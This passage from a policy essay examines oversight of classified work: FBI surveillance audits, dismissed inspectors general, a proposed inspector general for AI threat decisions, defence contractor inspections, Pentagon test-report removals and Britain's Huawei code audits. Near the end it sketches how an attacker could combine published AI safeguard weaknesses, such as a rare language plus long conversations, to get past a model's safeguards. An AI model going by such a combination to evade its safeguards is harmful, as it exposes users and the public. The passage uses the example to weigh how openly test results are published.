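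The FBI could not find the original file for four of the 29, and in three of those cases it did not know whether one had ever existed. The other 25 all had problems, about 20 each on average and around 65 in the worst.

FBI lawyers then searched the bureau's other records to see which problems were real. The Justice Department told the court about 209 errors in 27 of the applications. For another 209 claims, the FBI had the evidence but had not put adequate proof in the Woods file.

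| Kind of error | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Material, meaning it could have influenced the court | 4 | The application described a target's support for an organisation but not that the remarks were meant to provoke the police |
| Different from the source document | 93 | The target had returned from a different continent |
| Wrong date | 42 | The FBI had reviewed records in July, not November |
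| Typing error | 38 | "will be ready" instead of "I'll be ready" |
| No supporting document | 17 | The file did not show that a relative of the target had supplied the information |
| Wrong source of information | 15 | An informant had supplied what the application credited to public social media |

An article in Lawfare called the mistakes mostly technical and pointed out that none had affected the outcome of an application. The table partly supports this, since 80 of the 209 errors were wrong dates or typos. But the Justice Department office that decided which errors were material had also drafted the applications with the FBI.

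The 29 cases also cannot be used to estimate an error rate for all applications, because the auditors did not choose them at random. After the first findings, the FBI looked for the Woods files of more than 7,000 applications and found at least 183 missing or incomplete. That is under 3%, compared with 14% missing in the sample. Nobody similarly checked the facts in all 7,000 applications.

The audit's method would have missed some of what went wrong in the Page case, because an agent can have evidence for every statement in an application and still mislead the court by leaving out a fact that helps the target.

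### Why the court had not found the errors

The surveillance court hears only from the government. Its judges rely on the government's assurance that the facts in an application are right, and they do not routinely see the Woods file. A defendant in an ordinary criminal case may later be able to challenge a wiretap, but the target of secret surveillance usually never learns of it, which leaves nobody with a reason to look for mistakes in a position to do so.

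The government's internal checks were not much better. The official who swore that an application was true worked at FBI headquarters, usually lacked detailed knowledge of the case, and relied on the field office. A field office supervisor had to sign a statement that the file supported every claim, but the files generally contained no evidence of a thorough review. Justice Department lawyers inspected some applications but told the field offices in advance which ones.

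The auditors needed the underlying documents and the time to compare them with the application line by line, but no more knowledge of terrorism or the law than the judges had. The court had worried about inaccurate applications since at least 2000, but it was an inspector general who showed that the FBI was not following the procedure it had adopted in response.

### What changed afterwards

The FBI's director ordered more than 40 corrective actions after the Page report. Since July 2021, the agents who work on a case have usually sworn to the facts themselves. The Justice Department's lawyers planned to stop announcing which applications they would inspect. They also began a separate review for missing facts, which addresses the weakness in the audit's method. The FBI and the lawyers accepted all ten of the audit's recommendations, and Horowitz considered five of them complete by the time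 he published.

Some evidence from a related programme suggests that reforms like these can work. DOJ OIG (2025) found far fewer improper FBI searches of data collected under section 702 after reforms that began in 2019 and a new law in 2024. Inspectors general were not solely responsible for the drop, because the surveillance court and Congress had also been pressing the FBI.

The gains may not last, because an inspector general can recommend that an agency check its own work but cannot make a later director keep the staff who do it. In 2020 the attorney general authorised an Office of Internal Auditing inside the FBI to check surveillance routinely. The Independent's *FBI closes unit that watched for misuse of national security surveillance* reported that the bureau's new director, Kash Patel, had shut the office.

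### Findings the public cannot read

Horowitz could publish error counts and describe typical mistakes without naming the targets. Some findings never reach the public. On 11 December 2025, the Defense Department's inspector general issued report DODIG-2026-030, which the Senate Armed Services Committee had ordered in a secret annex to the annual defence bill. The web page for DoD OIG's *Management Advisory* (2025) gives the report's date, number and origin, but not its subject. No redacted version is available.

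The report may still be useful, because the committee that asked for it can question officials and change the law or the budget. But voters can't tell whether the inspector general found a serious failure or a minor accounting problem, or whether anyone fixed it. The Pentagon's weapons-testing office, by contrast, publishes at least part of its findings on many secret weapons. Similarly, an inspector general could often publish the number of recommendations and how many the department had accepted.

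### The dismissals of January 2025

The president may dismiss an inspector general, but must first give Congress 30 days' notice and detailed reasons. On 24 January 2025, President Trump dismissed 17 inspectors general without giving either. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's entry on *Storch v. Hegseth*, they received a two-sentence email citing "changing priorities", and their agencies cut off their access to buildings and computers.

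Eight of the dismissed inspectors general sued. In September 2025 Judge Ana Reyes called it "obvious" that the president had broken the law, as Government Executive (2025) reported, but she refused to reinstate them because Trump could have given notice and dismissed them again a month later. She put the rest of the case on hold until the Supreme Court ruled on the president's power to dismiss members of independent agencies.

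That ruling, which also hurt the dismissed members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, came in June 2026 (CBS News, *Supreme Court expands presidential firing power, overturning 90-year-old ruling*). It does not directly settle the inspectors general's case, because their law never stopped the president from dismissing them. They rely on a much weaker protection, the president's duty to wait before dismissing them and to explain why. In July 2026 Reyes told both sides to prepare for the next stage, in which they could ask her to decide the case without a trial.

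The lead plaintiff, Robert Storch, had been the Defense Department's inspector general. American Oversight's *Trump’s Illegal Firing of Inspectors General* notes that in late 2024 his office had begun reviewing whether Elon Musk's company SpaceX was following reporting rules meant to protect state secrets. Musk was then a close ally of Trump. American Oversight campaigns against the administration, and the timing does not prove that the review led to Storch's dismissal. But Congress received no detailed reasons for the dismissal that it could have tested.

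### Following information from one agency to another

An American inspector general normally covers one department, but threat information often passes through several. This mismatch can be dangerous. In 2002, for example, the United States sent Maher Arar, a Canadian engineer, to Syria, where he was tortured. A Canadian public inquiry found in 2006 that Canadian police had wrongly described him to the Americans as an Islamic extremist, and that the Americans had very likely relied on this. The judge who led the inquiry recommended changes so that review bodies could follow a case across agencies.

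Canada set up the National Security and Intelligence Review Agency in 2019. It can review national security work in any federal department, and it must report every year on how departments share security information with each other under the Security of Canada Information Disclosure Act. Australia's Inspector-General of Intelligence and Security, a post created in the 1980s, covers the country's main intelligence agencies and can examine other parts of the government if the prime minister asks.

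| | US departmental inspector general | Canadian review agency | Australian Inspector-General |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the checker | The president, with the Senate's consent | The government, after consulting other party leaders | The government, after consulting the opposition leader |
| What the checker sees | One department's records, with some exceptions | Security records across the federal government, except cabinet secrets | Intelligence agencies' records, and evidence from anyone with relevant information |
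| What the checker may publish | Findings without classified details | Findings without classified details | Findings without classified details |
| What follows | Recommendations | Recommendations | Recommendations |

The Australian inspector general has the strongest powers to gather facts. During a formal inquiry, she can compel people, including those at private companies, to answer questions under oath, and they cannot refuse on the grounds that the answer is secret. But she would be judging the agency's conduct, and a company would not have to answer to her for its own decision.

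### What an inspector general for AI threat decisions would need

No existing inspector general could trace the June 2026 warning from Amazon's telephone call to the withdrawal of Anthropic's models. The Commerce Department's inspector general could examine the letter, and those of the intelligence agencies could examine any intelligence behind it. None of them covers the White House, where two offices later asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6.

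An inspector general for these decisions would therefore need authority over every federal body that handled a warning, including White House offices. A president would object that this exposes confidential advice. A possible compromise, based on the Canadian exception for cabinet secrets, is to let the inspector general see the facts that reached the White House but not the advice that staff gave the president.

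She would also need records to audit, such as a log of the disputed telephone calls of 12 June. Before restricting a model, officials could assemble the equivalent of a Woods file, with a note of each conversation and a document supporting each factual claim. In an emergency, they could issue the order first and complete the file within about a week. Surveillance law already lets the attorney general approve urgent monitoring and then apply to the court within seven days.

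Checking a file of this kind would not be enough because, like the Woods audit, it could not catch omissions. Officials could quote Amazon's report accurately but leave out that much weaker models had found the same flaws. The inspector general would need technical staff to repeat the test on other models and ask whether the officials had done so.

Finally, she would have to compare the original intelligence with what officials told the company and what the company did. In the invented case of the network-scanning feature, an inspector general with the original report could have caught that officials had confused two products, which the retired judge might have missed. She could then publish the dates of the warning and the decision, and say whether the file had supported the claims, without describing the source.

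To keep companies willing to report threats, Congress could add a firewall like the one in Hersman's plan and let the inspector general use their records only to judge the government. But then nobody outside a company would judge whether it had reacted sensibly to a warning. Evaluators placed inside AI companies could make some of those judgments, though they might not have the clearances to read the warning.

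### Where an AI company's employee can take a concern

An employee may notice a bad decision before an inspector general does. If she works on a contract for an intelligence agency, she can report it to the agency's inspector general and use the urgent-concern route. Federal law protects her from reprisals for doing so, including the loss of her clearance. Employees on other government contracts can report to the inspector general of the department concerned.

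Her position is less certain if she has a clearance only so that officials can brief her, as in the invented case. Anyone may contact an inspector general, but the urgent-concern law was written for government staff and contractors. Either way, she must use a channel approved for classified information. Telling a journalist, or her own lawyer if the lawyer has no clearance, could be a crime even if she is right about the mistake.

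California's SB 53, a law on frontier AI that took effect in January 2026, protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. Their employer may not punish them for reporting concerns to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, or a manager or colleague with the power to investigate. To be protected, they must have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the law's rules or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a "catastrophic risk". Broadly, that means a single incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion of damage. The largest developers must also offer an anonymous way to report concerns internally and give anyone who uses it monthly updates on the company's response.

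A state law cannot authorise anyone to give federal secrets to a state official. An employee with a classified concern would therefore have to report it to a federal authority, and SB 53 could protect her job if she took it to an inspector general through a secure channel.

SB 53 is also poorly suited to an employee who thinks her company has been too cautious, for example by withdrawing a useful model because of a weak secret warning. The withdrawal probably creates no catastrophic risk and breaks none of the law's rules. Another California law protects employees who report suspected lawbreaking to the government, but acting on thin evidence is often legal. She could still send her account to the inspector general, but with little assurance that either law would protect her job.

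## Audits of secret work in defence procurement

Inspectors general examine what the government does. When a private company does secret work for the government, its contract imposes most of the checks. The company must admit security inspectors, show its accounts to auditors with clearances and, if it has foreign owners, sometimes accept government-approved directors. A separate Pentagon office judges whether the weapons work, and Congress requires it to report in a form the public can read.

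### How a company gets a facility clearance

Before a company can handle classified information, it needs a facility clearance, which is the government's finding that it can trust the business as a whole. A company can't apply just because it would like one. A government agency or an already cleared contractor has to sponsor it for work that requires access. The conditions are in a federal rule on eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations. Among other things, the company must:

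- exist under American law and be located in the United States;
- have a record of integrity and lawful conduct;
- appoint a senior manager, a security officer and an official who watches for insider threats, all with personal clearances;
- be free of foreign influence strong enough to make a clearance contrary to the national interest.

Each employee who sees classified material also needs a personal clearance, but companies may not request clearances to build a reserve of cleared staff. An AI company that wanted twenty cleared engineers ready for the next secret warning would therefore need classified work for them to do.

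The rule also requires the senior manager to "make decisions based on classified threat reporting". This duty is about protecting secrets, not selling products, but it means that cleared companies routinely act on intelligence that most of their staff and shareholders cannot see.

### What the inspectors check

The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) inspects most cleared companies. The law professor Andrew Verstein reported in *The Corporate Governance of National Security* (2018) that the DCSA, then called the Defense Security Service, oversaw some 13,000 entities on behalf of thirty agencies.

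A DCSA review is a kind of secure audit, an inspection of secret or proprietary material that doesn't let the material leave the site. The agency decides how often to visit based on the risk. It usually gives notice but may arrive unannounced. Inspectors can interview employees in private and examine any area or container that the company controls. Between visits, the company must inspect itself at least once a year and keep a written report for DCSA. The company's senior manager must certify that it has corrected any problems.

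Unlike inspectors general, DCSA can directly cost a company money. It can invalidate the company's clearance, which stops the company from winning new classified contracts but may let it finish existing ones. If the company can't or won't protect secrets, DCSA can revoke the clearance, and the company must then return or dispose of all its classified material.

But these reviews check only whether a company protects its secrets, not whether the intelligence in them is true. The public also learns little about individual companies. Verstein could report that 17% of facilities earned a "commendable" rating in 2012, for example, but that figure doesn't identify the contractors that did badly. The agency's own director told staff in 2011 that they had been "remiss in our fundamental oversight responsibilities".

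### Cost audits by cleared auditors

Secrecy makes overcharging easier, because rivals and journalists can't compare prices. The Defense Contract Audit Agency, a separate Pentagon body, has auditors with security clearances who examine the costs of classified contracts. They do much the same work as auditors of ordinary contracts, but inside secure sites.

When a company bills the Pentagon for an engineer's time on a secret AI system, an auditor can compare the bill with the company's timesheets and payroll, and ask the engineer what she worked on. If the contract repays the company's costs, each cost must be reasonable and belong to that contract. The auditor can question a cost that fails this test, but the official in charge of the contract decides whether to refuse payment, and the company can appeal. Auditors have less to check when companies have competed for a fixed-price contract,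 because the government pays the agreed price whatever the work costs.

The audit agency reports yearly totals to Congress, so the public can learn how much spending its auditors questioned overall, but not which secret programme overcharged. An auditor can also confirm that a company spent $10 million on safety tests without knowing whether the tests were any good.

### Directors who answer partly to the state

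A foreign owner could use its control of a contractor to obtain secrets or disrupt the work. The government often lets foreign-owned contractors keep their clearances if they change how their boards work, because it would lose useful technology if it refused to buy from them. Verstein counted 393 companies with government-approved outside directors or their equivalent. Companies under these arrangements include the American operations of BAE and Rolls-Royce.

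The special security agreement and the proxy agreement are the two strongest arrangements in common use. DCSA's *Mitigation Agreements* and Verstein's study describe how they differ.

| | Special security agreement | Proxy agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign owner's role | Keeps a voice on the board | Gives up nearly all control, except over matters such as mergers and bankruptcy |
| Government-approved members | Three outside directors | Three proxy holders, who elect the other directors |
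| Who chooses them | The owner nominates them and DCSA approves | The owner nominates the first three and DCSA approves; the holders then pick successors, subject to limited vetoes |
| Access to the most sensitive secrets | May need a special government finding | No extra limits |
| Removal | Only with DCSA's approval | Only for gross negligence, wilful misconduct or breach of the agreement, with government approval |

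Outside directors must be American citizens with security clearances and no earlier ties to the company. They can see classified information that the work requires, while the directors who represent the foreign owner cannot, even when it is important to the business. Under the agreement, outside directors must perform their duties in a way they believe serves the national interest. This departs from American company law, under which directors normally owe their loyalty to the company and its shareholders.

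The outside directors also sit on a government security committee with the company's cleared officers. The committee oversees classified work and exports of controlled technology. It meets DCSA at least once a year and tells the agency about security failures, changes of senior staff and planned mergers. Its members must certify each year that the company has followed the five-year agreement.

Removing an outside director is very hard. DCSA must agree to the removal and approve a successor, except in emergencies involving illegal conduct or harm to the company. One former senior official told Verstein that "literally never showing up to a board meeting" would be a good reason for removal, and could not recall any removal in five years. In *Navigating Foreign Ownership Mitigation in the Commercial Space Era*, the lawyers Brower and Capito (2025) warn that a problematic outside director may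 complain to the government about improper control.

This protection can also shield directors who are poorly suited to the job. Verstein heard of one former senior officer on a board who could not use a laptop, and another whose jargon only his personal assistant could translate. Protection from dismissal does not guarantee independence either, because the owner nominates the first directors and a director may want seats on other boards. Government auditors found one proxy holder whose consulting firm did substantial business with the foreign owner. At another company, a proxy holder was also chief executive, a job that paid almost six times his fee as a proxy holder.

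Foreign-owned companies earned top inspection ratings about as often as other contractors, but in a 2011 Pentagon report, 1.7% of them had one of the two lowest ratings, compared with 0.7% of the rest. Neither comparison isolates the effect of the directors, because these companies may pose greater risks and DCSA also watches them more closely. Outsiders cannot investigate much further, because the government refused to give Verstein a list of the companies or their directors, saying that spies and terrorists could use it.

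### What an AI company's board could copy

An American-owned AI company would not normally need such an agreement, but its board could borrow parts of it. Verstein suggests that similar arrangements might suit domestic military contractors and large banks. The most useful parts for a board that acts on secret warnings are the director's access to information, her protection from dismissal and her duty to certify each year what the company has done.

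The director's duty to the government would have to change. That duty makes sense when the danger is a foreign owner, but in June 2026 the dispute was between Anthropic and the government. A director with this duty might have been able to read the intelligence behind the order, but she would have reported to the government, not to the customers who lost access.

A better version would have a director with a security clearance review every restriction that rested on secret information. The company could remove her only with the consent of an outside panel. Each year she would publish how many restrictions she had reviewed, how often she had seen the original intelligence, and how often she had disagreed with the company. Delaware law could accommodate this role because Anthropic and OpenAI are both public benefit corporations, whose directors must weigh a public purpose alongside shareholders'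 interests. But shareholders can normally dismiss directors, so they would have to agree to the limit on removing her.

The government would still control her clearance and her need to know. A company that ignored her would also face less pressure than a defence contractor, which may depend on classified contracts for its survival. Her strongest sanction might be to resign and say publicly that the company had overruled her.

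### The Pentagon's weapons testers

In 1983 Congress gave the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation the job of establishing whether weapons work, which security inspectors and cost auditors do not do. Congress acted after scandals that included the M16 rifle jamming in Vietnam. Operational tests are trials of a weapon under conditions like those of combat. The armed services carry out most of these tests, and the director's staff judge whether they were adequate and what they showed.

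The president nominates the director and the Senate confirms the choice. The staff can work with classified data, and the director reports to both the defence secretary and Congress. But officials told CNN that the office cannot shut down a programme when it finds a problem. Its influence depends on other people reading and acting on its findings.

Congress therefore requires that when the director's annual report is classified or carries other limits on distribution, the director must at the same time give Congress a version that "is unclassified and does not require safeguarding or dissemination controls". This rule is unusually strong, because most oversight arrangements for secret work leave publication to officials' discretion.

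### The staff cuts of 2025

In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered drastic cuts to the office. He wrote that it had redundant functions that the law did not require, and that the changes would save $300 million a year. A year later the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, examined the effects in *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026).

Hegseth cut the office's civilian posts from 126, of which 106 were filled, to 30, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). The number had risen to 45 by September 2025. GAO found that the remaining staff had taken on more work than they could handle, some of it in fields they did not know well. They also had trouble getting test data for about two months when Hegseth's order stopped a support contract. Losing some of their secure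 workspace made it harder for them to oversee classified programmes.

The number of weapons on the office's oversight list fell from 265 to 173 in a year. Some programmes had finished testing, merged or ended, so staff cuts do not explain the whole drop. Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) also reported that the office covered only 15 of roughly 110 programmes on a fast-track route for new weapons. The office's staff feared the armed services could use that route to avoid tests the law requires for other weapons.

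The Pentagon's testing office, which Congress created partly because of a faulty rifle, now oversees less of the testing for some programmes, including the army's new rifle, the XM7. According to Defense-Aerospace's *Pentagon Restructures Testing Office and Oversight List, Prompting Questions Over XM7 Testing*, the office still oversees the rifle's live-fire tests but no longer its operational ones.

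GAO found a greater risk that weapons would reach troops with undocumented faults, but it did not identify any such weapon. It also noted that the reorganisation had streamlined some processes. GAO raised questions for Congress, including whether the law should explicitly require oversight of classified programmes. These programmes most need an internal checker because journalists and outside engineers cannot easily examine them.

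### Twenty-five years of reports

On 30 July 2026 the office removed the links to 25 years of its annual reports from its public website. Its director, Amy Henninger, ordered the removal, according to Babel's *Pentagon closes access to weapons test reports*, which relied on Bloomberg's reporting. After that, readers needed a military access card, which requires an FBI background check.

The Pentagon said adversaries could use AI and other tools to "compile disparate, unclassified data points" into detailed profiles of American weaknesses, according to Responsible Statecraft's *Why would the Pentagon want to hide weapons testing results?*. An official said the office had moved the reports to a secure network. But on 17 August the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a non-profit watchdog, found that the files were still on the public site for anyone who knew the addresses. It copied them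 into its own archive. It is hard to see why the Pentagon left the reports on the public site for more than two weeks if it considered them an urgent danger.

POGO argued that the removal appeared to break the law. Besides the rule on unclassified versions, another statute requires the Pentagon to post online the reports it must by law send to Congress. Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross, both Democrats, made a similar objection in a letter to Hegseth (Office of Senator Warren, 2026). They asked him to explain by 26 August what analysis had led to the decision and when the reports would return. Defense News quoted Gabe Murphy of Taxpayers for Common Sense, who found it "suspicious" that officials had gutted the office before proposing a huge increase in military spending.

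In POGO's *Administration's Attacks on Pentagon Oversight Will Enable Wasteful Spending and Endanger Troops*, the group's defence specialist said the administration was keeping Congress in the dark. If that claim rests on the website alone, it goes too far, because the office must still send its reports to Congress. Voters, journalists and outside engineers lost more than Congress did, though they may have lost less than the 25 years suggest. Winslow Wheeler, a former congressional budget analyst, told Responsible Statecraft that recent reports were already much less informative than older ones.

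The Pentagon had tried to restrict these reports before it gave AI as the reason. It took them off its website after the attacks of 11 September 2001, although people could still request printed copies. Tom Christie, the director at the time, later told the Center for Public Integrity that the thinking had been "why advertise that our weapons don't work". He favoured putting the reports back online and keeping sensitive details in a classified version. Under President Biden, officials tried to mark the reports as controlled unclassified information but gave up after public criticism. This history is a reason to distrust the AI explanation, but it doesn't show that it is wrong.

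### Can harmless facts add up to a dangerous one?

The Pentagon's reason is the aggregation argument that facts may be harmless separately but dangerous together. In an invented example, a reader learns from one test report that a radar works poorly in heavy rain, from another that a certain missile battery depends on this radar, and from a public contract which base has the battery. By combining the three, the reader can work out where to attack and in what weather.

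Executive Order 13526 already lets officials classify a collection of unclassified facts if the collection reveals an additional connection that meets the standard for classification. Officials therefore have to identify what the collection reveals, but the Pentagon's public explanation described the danger only in general terms.

AI does make the argument stronger, because it can read thousands of pages quickly and compare them with budgets, contracts and repair records. A large foreign intelligence service could always pay analysts to do this, so the change probably matters most for smaller states and armed groups. But as POGO noted, the office's website still listed every annual report since 2000 in May 2026. Any adversary that wanted the reports could already have copied them, and POGO's archive is open to everyone. Removing the reports could therefore do little to protect what they contained,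 though withholding details from future reports could do more.

The Pentagon could also test its claim. Cleared analysts could ask an AI system to build a profile of a weapon's weaknesses from all public sources, first with the test reports and then without them. If the profiles were almost the same, hiding the reports would achieve little. If the reports added something dangerous, officials could remove those details and keep the rest public. An inspector general or GAO could check the experiment and publish the conclusion but not the profiles.

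Public oversight depends on the same comparisons between reports that could help an enemy. A member of the public who reads ten years of reports may notice that the Pentagon keeps buying an aircraft with the same unrepaired fault, and so may an enemy. Officials can reasonably withhold the details of a serious fault while troops still rely on the weapon. But the reason for secrecy largely disappears once the Pentagon has repaired the fault or retired the weapon, so it cannot justify withholding 25 years of reports at once.

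Without a limit like this, officials could use the aggregation argument to hide almost anything, since nearly every public fact about the armed forces could help an enemy when combined with enough others. In July 2026 the Pentagon also blocked a GAO report on the F-35 fighter because it contained controlled unclassified information. GAO's assessments were the other main public source on large weapons programmes. If Congress now thinks AI has made the unclassified reports too dangerous, it can change the law that requires them.

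### The same argument about AI tests

Officials or companies could use the aggregation argument to withhold the results of AI safety tests. Suppose one laboratory reports that a model's safeguards are weaker in a rare language, and another finds that they weaken in long conversations. An attacker could combine the two results and try a long conversation in that language. The US Commerce Department already made some information about its AI testing harder to find in May 2026, when it removed details of its testing agreements with Google, xAI and Microsoft from its website (Reuters, *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website*, 2026).

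The argument for secrecy is weaker for most AI test results than for weapons. Anyone with an account can test a public AI model for faults, whereas a foreign army can't get access to an American fighter jet to do the same. A determined attacker therefore learns less from a published score. Companies can also often repair a safeguard much faster than the Pentagon can repair an aircraft, so they need to withhold results for less time.

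The argument is stronger for a model that the public can't use, or for a weakness that the company has not yet fixed. A precise description of such a weakness could save an attacker weeks of work, and she could exploit it at once from her own computer. A general score on hacking ability, or the share of attacks that a safeguard blocked, would help her much less. These figures are more useful to a hospital deciding whether to buy the model, because the hospital probably has no staff who could run the tests.

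## Audits of suspect equipment in telecoms security

A telephone company that buys network equipment, like a hospital that buys an AI model, can't easily test what it is buying. The problem is worse if a hostile government might control the seller. From 2010 Britain tried to solve it by having engineers with security clearances inspect the products of Huawei, the Chinese equipment maker. Their findings reached the public in unusual detail, and most were bad for Huawei. But the findings could not settle whether Huawei's equipment should stay in British networks.

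### How Huawei entered the British network

In 2003 BT, which runs much of Britain's telephone network, told officials that Huawei wanted to supply part of a £10 billion upgrade. It signed a contract with Huawei in 2005. Officials did not tell ministers about the security concerns until 2006, according to the Intelligence and Security Committee's *Foreign involvement in the Critical National Infrastructure* (2013). The committee's members come from both Houses of Parliament and can see secret material.

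Officials first told the committee that the government could not block the contract. They later admitted that they had known of a legal power to intervene but had feared the trade, financial and diplomatic consequences of using it. Ministers had no chance to weigh those consequences against the security risk until the contract was a year old.

### Who owned, paid and cleared the inspectors

The Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre opened in Banbury, Oxfordshire, in November 2010. Huawei owned it, paid for it and employed its staff, but the government controlled their security clearances. Almost everyone needed Developed Vetting, the level required for members of the intelligence services. New recruits worked under escort until they passed, which typically took six months. Three recruits failed in 2017 and had to leave. By the end of 2018 the centre had 38 staff.

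The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which is part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, directed the technical work. An inspection went roughly like this:

1. The NCSC, the telephone companies and the evaluation centre agreed a programme for the year, and the NCSC signed it off. It wanted the centre to examine every relevant product at least once every two years.
2. Huawei's headquarters sent the equipment and its source code, the instructions that programmers write and can read. The code went to a secure building that both the British government and Huawei had approved.
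3. The engineers searched the code with their own software tools, because there was far too much to read line by line. They also tested the equipment in copies of the telephone companies' networks.
4. They reported any flaws to the NCSC, the affected telephone companies and Huawei at the same time.
5. Huawei repaired the flaws, and the centre could check whether the repairs worked.

The NCSC could make an exception at the fourth step. In 2019 it delayed giving Huawei the full details of a flaw of national significance so that British companies could protect themselves first.

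### The complaint that Huawei was policing itself

The committee's members had assumed that Huawei paid for the centre but GCHQ ran it, and they were alarmed to learn otherwise. They also found that only three of the five British companies using Huawei's equipment used the centre, and that Huawei had not begun to release all the code the centre needed until March 2012.

GCHQ replied that Huawei's own employees could get into internal systems that the company almost never opened to outsiders, such as its database of known flaws, and that they could press Huawei's engineers in China to improve their work. The committee was not persuaded, pointing out that better engineering would not protect Britain against flaws planted on purpose. It recommended that GCHQ employ the centre's staff or, failing that, supervise the centre more closely and help to choose who worked there.

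The UK Government's *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre* (2013), a review by the National Security Adviser, concluded that the centre's staff should stay with Huawei, and the government agreed. Huawei had non-disclosure agreements with hundreds of suppliers, which would make it harder to show their code to government employees. The review also warned that taxpayers could become liable if GCHQ stood between Huawei and its customers. But it gave GCHQ the leading role in senior appointments and created an Oversight Board and a yearly audit of the centre's independence.

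The head of the NCSC chaired the board, and a senior Huawei executive was the deputy chair. Other members came from government departments, BT, Vodafone and Huawei. The board tried to reach consensus, but GCHQ had the final say. The board reported each year to the National Security Adviser and published its reports.

Ernst & Young, an accounting firm, sent auditors with clearances to check whether Huawei's headquarters could interfere with the centre through its budget, hiring or deliveries of code. They found no major concerns. Their audit did not cover the competence of the staff or the quality of their tests. The NCSC reviewed those itself and vouched for the centre's results, although it also approved the centre's work programme and led its senior appointments. As a result, nobody outside government and Huawei checked the technical work.

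The committee's fear that Huawei would soften the findings proved largely unfounded, at least on the quality of its software. Huawei's executives on the board agreed to every report from 2018 to 2021, including some very harsh ones. None of those reports had a confidential annex, so the public could read the board's full analysis.

### Matching source code to running code

The engineers examined source code, but network equipment runs binaries, which are files that people can hardly read. A program called a compiler makes each binary from source code. If Huawei sent the centre clean source code but sold equipment with a binary made from different code, the inspection would be worthless.

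The usual way to rule this out is for the engineers to compile the source code themselves, with the same tools and settings, and compare the result with the binary in the network. The two files need not be identical, since a compiler may insert the date, for instance, but the engineers must be able to explain every difference. The board called this "binary equivalence".

The centre struggled to do this for years. It emerged that Huawei's headquarters had been sending only part of the source code for each product. Huawei sent everything again by December 2017, and every new package contained more code than the old one, according to the *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2018* (2018). The centre and Huawei then tried to make four products that anyone could rebuild from source, and succeeded with one.

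A year later no British company had been able to install even that version, because it was incompatible with the rest of their equipment. The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2019* (2019) blamed the way Huawei built its software. The computers used for compiling still had files from earlier jobs. Some compilers could produce different binaries from the same source code. Components with the same version number differed significantly. The board therefore could not be confident that British networks were running the code the centre had examined.

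Careless engineering explains the mismatches well enough, so they were not evidence that Huawei had swapped the code. But the same carelessness would have made a deliberate swap very hard to notice. Even a match would have shown only that the engineers had examined the right code, which could still have been unsafe.

| Report | Products evaluated in the previous year | Matching source to binary | Board's overall judgement |
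|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 27 | One of four trial products | Limited assurance |
| 2019 | 39 | No more confirmed, and the first not in use | Limited assurance |
| 2020 | 42 | Eight product versions | Limited assurance |
| 2021 | 24, in a year of lockdowns | Eight product versions | Individual flaws repaired, but software quality no better overall |

### What the board found in 2018 and 2019

The HCSEC Oversight Board's *2016 Annual Report* (2016) assured the National Security Adviser that any risks from Huawei were "sufficiently mitigated". In July 2018 the board said it could give only limited assurance of this. One reason was the trouble with matching code. The other was that many Huawei products relied on another company's operating system, which would lose normal support in 2020, although Huawei expected some of the products to last longer. Without support, new flaws in the operating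 system might go unrepaired.

The findings in the 2019 report were worse. The centre had reported several hundred vulnerabilities and other problems to British companies in a year, and some flaws it had reported earlier were still present in newer versions. The board found "no material progress" on the problems raised in 2018.

It supported this with an unusually specific comparison of two versions of Huawei's software for a 4G base station, the equipment that connects mobile phones to the network. Huawei had intended the later version to include all its recent improvements. The engineers looked at OpenSSL, free and widely used security software that its developers often update to repair flaws. The earlier version contained 70 full copies of OpenSSL, from four releases, and 304 partial copies. The later version was better, with six full copies and 17 partial ones, but it still seemed to contain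 ten publicly known OpenSSL flaws, some of them public since 2006.

They also counted how often the software used unsafe commands for copying data. These commands do not check whether the data fits in the space available, so an attacker can sometimes send too much and take over the machine. Huawei's own rules required programmers to use safe versions.

| Type of command | Safe uses | Unsafe uses | Unsafe share |
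|---|---|---|---|
| Copying blocks of memory | Over 5,000 | Over 600 | About 11% |
| Copying text | Over 1,400 | Over 400 | About 22% |
| Formatting text | Over 2,000 | Almost 200 | About 9% |

In some places, programmers had given an unsafe command the name of a safe one. A manager who searched the source code for forbidden commands would have missed these cases. The board suspected that some developers were hiding bad practice instead of correcting it.

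Huawei promised to spend $2 billion over five years on better engineering. The board welcomed the money but called it a proposed budget for "as yet unspecified activities", and noted that similar promises since 2012 had brought no discernible improvement.

"Limited assurance" referred to whether Britain could manage the risks from Huawei's equipment over the long term. It did not mean that networks had become less secure than the year before, and the board pointed out that telephone companies could plan better defences because they now knew about the flaws.

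The board could not make anyone act on its findings or decide which equipment companies bought. The NCSC had more influence. According to the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2020* (2020), the centre found critical flaws in fixed-line equipment in 2019, and telephone companies had to take "extraordinary action" to protect themselves. Huawei's repairs introduced another serious flaw, and the NCSC then required it to rewrite the code entirely.

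### Bad engineering and hostile intent

The audit could show whether Huawei made its equipment badly. Politicians also wanted to know whether the Chinese state would use the equipment to spy on Britain or cut off its communications. The questions overlap because a spy can exploit an accidental flaw, but answering one does not answer the other.

The board wrote in 2019 that the NCSC did not believe the defects were the result of Chinese state interference. Huawei's chairman at the time, Guo Ping, responded that the report confirmed there were no "backdoors", or secret ways in, in Huawei's technology (Huawei (2019)). That goes well beyond the board's findings, because the board had just explained that it could not be sure the centre was examining the right code. A competent spy would also make a backdoor look like an ordinary mistake, which would be hard to pick out from the hundreds of ordinary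 mistakes in this software. Even a perfect inspection could not rule out a backdoor in an update sent the following month.

Huawei's critics could misuse the report too. Sloppy code is not a sign of hostile intent, and a government planning to use a backdoor might well prefer one that criminals could not find. The public also could not tell whether Huawei was worse than its main rivals, Ericsson and Nokia, because Britain had no similar centre publishing flaws in their equipment.

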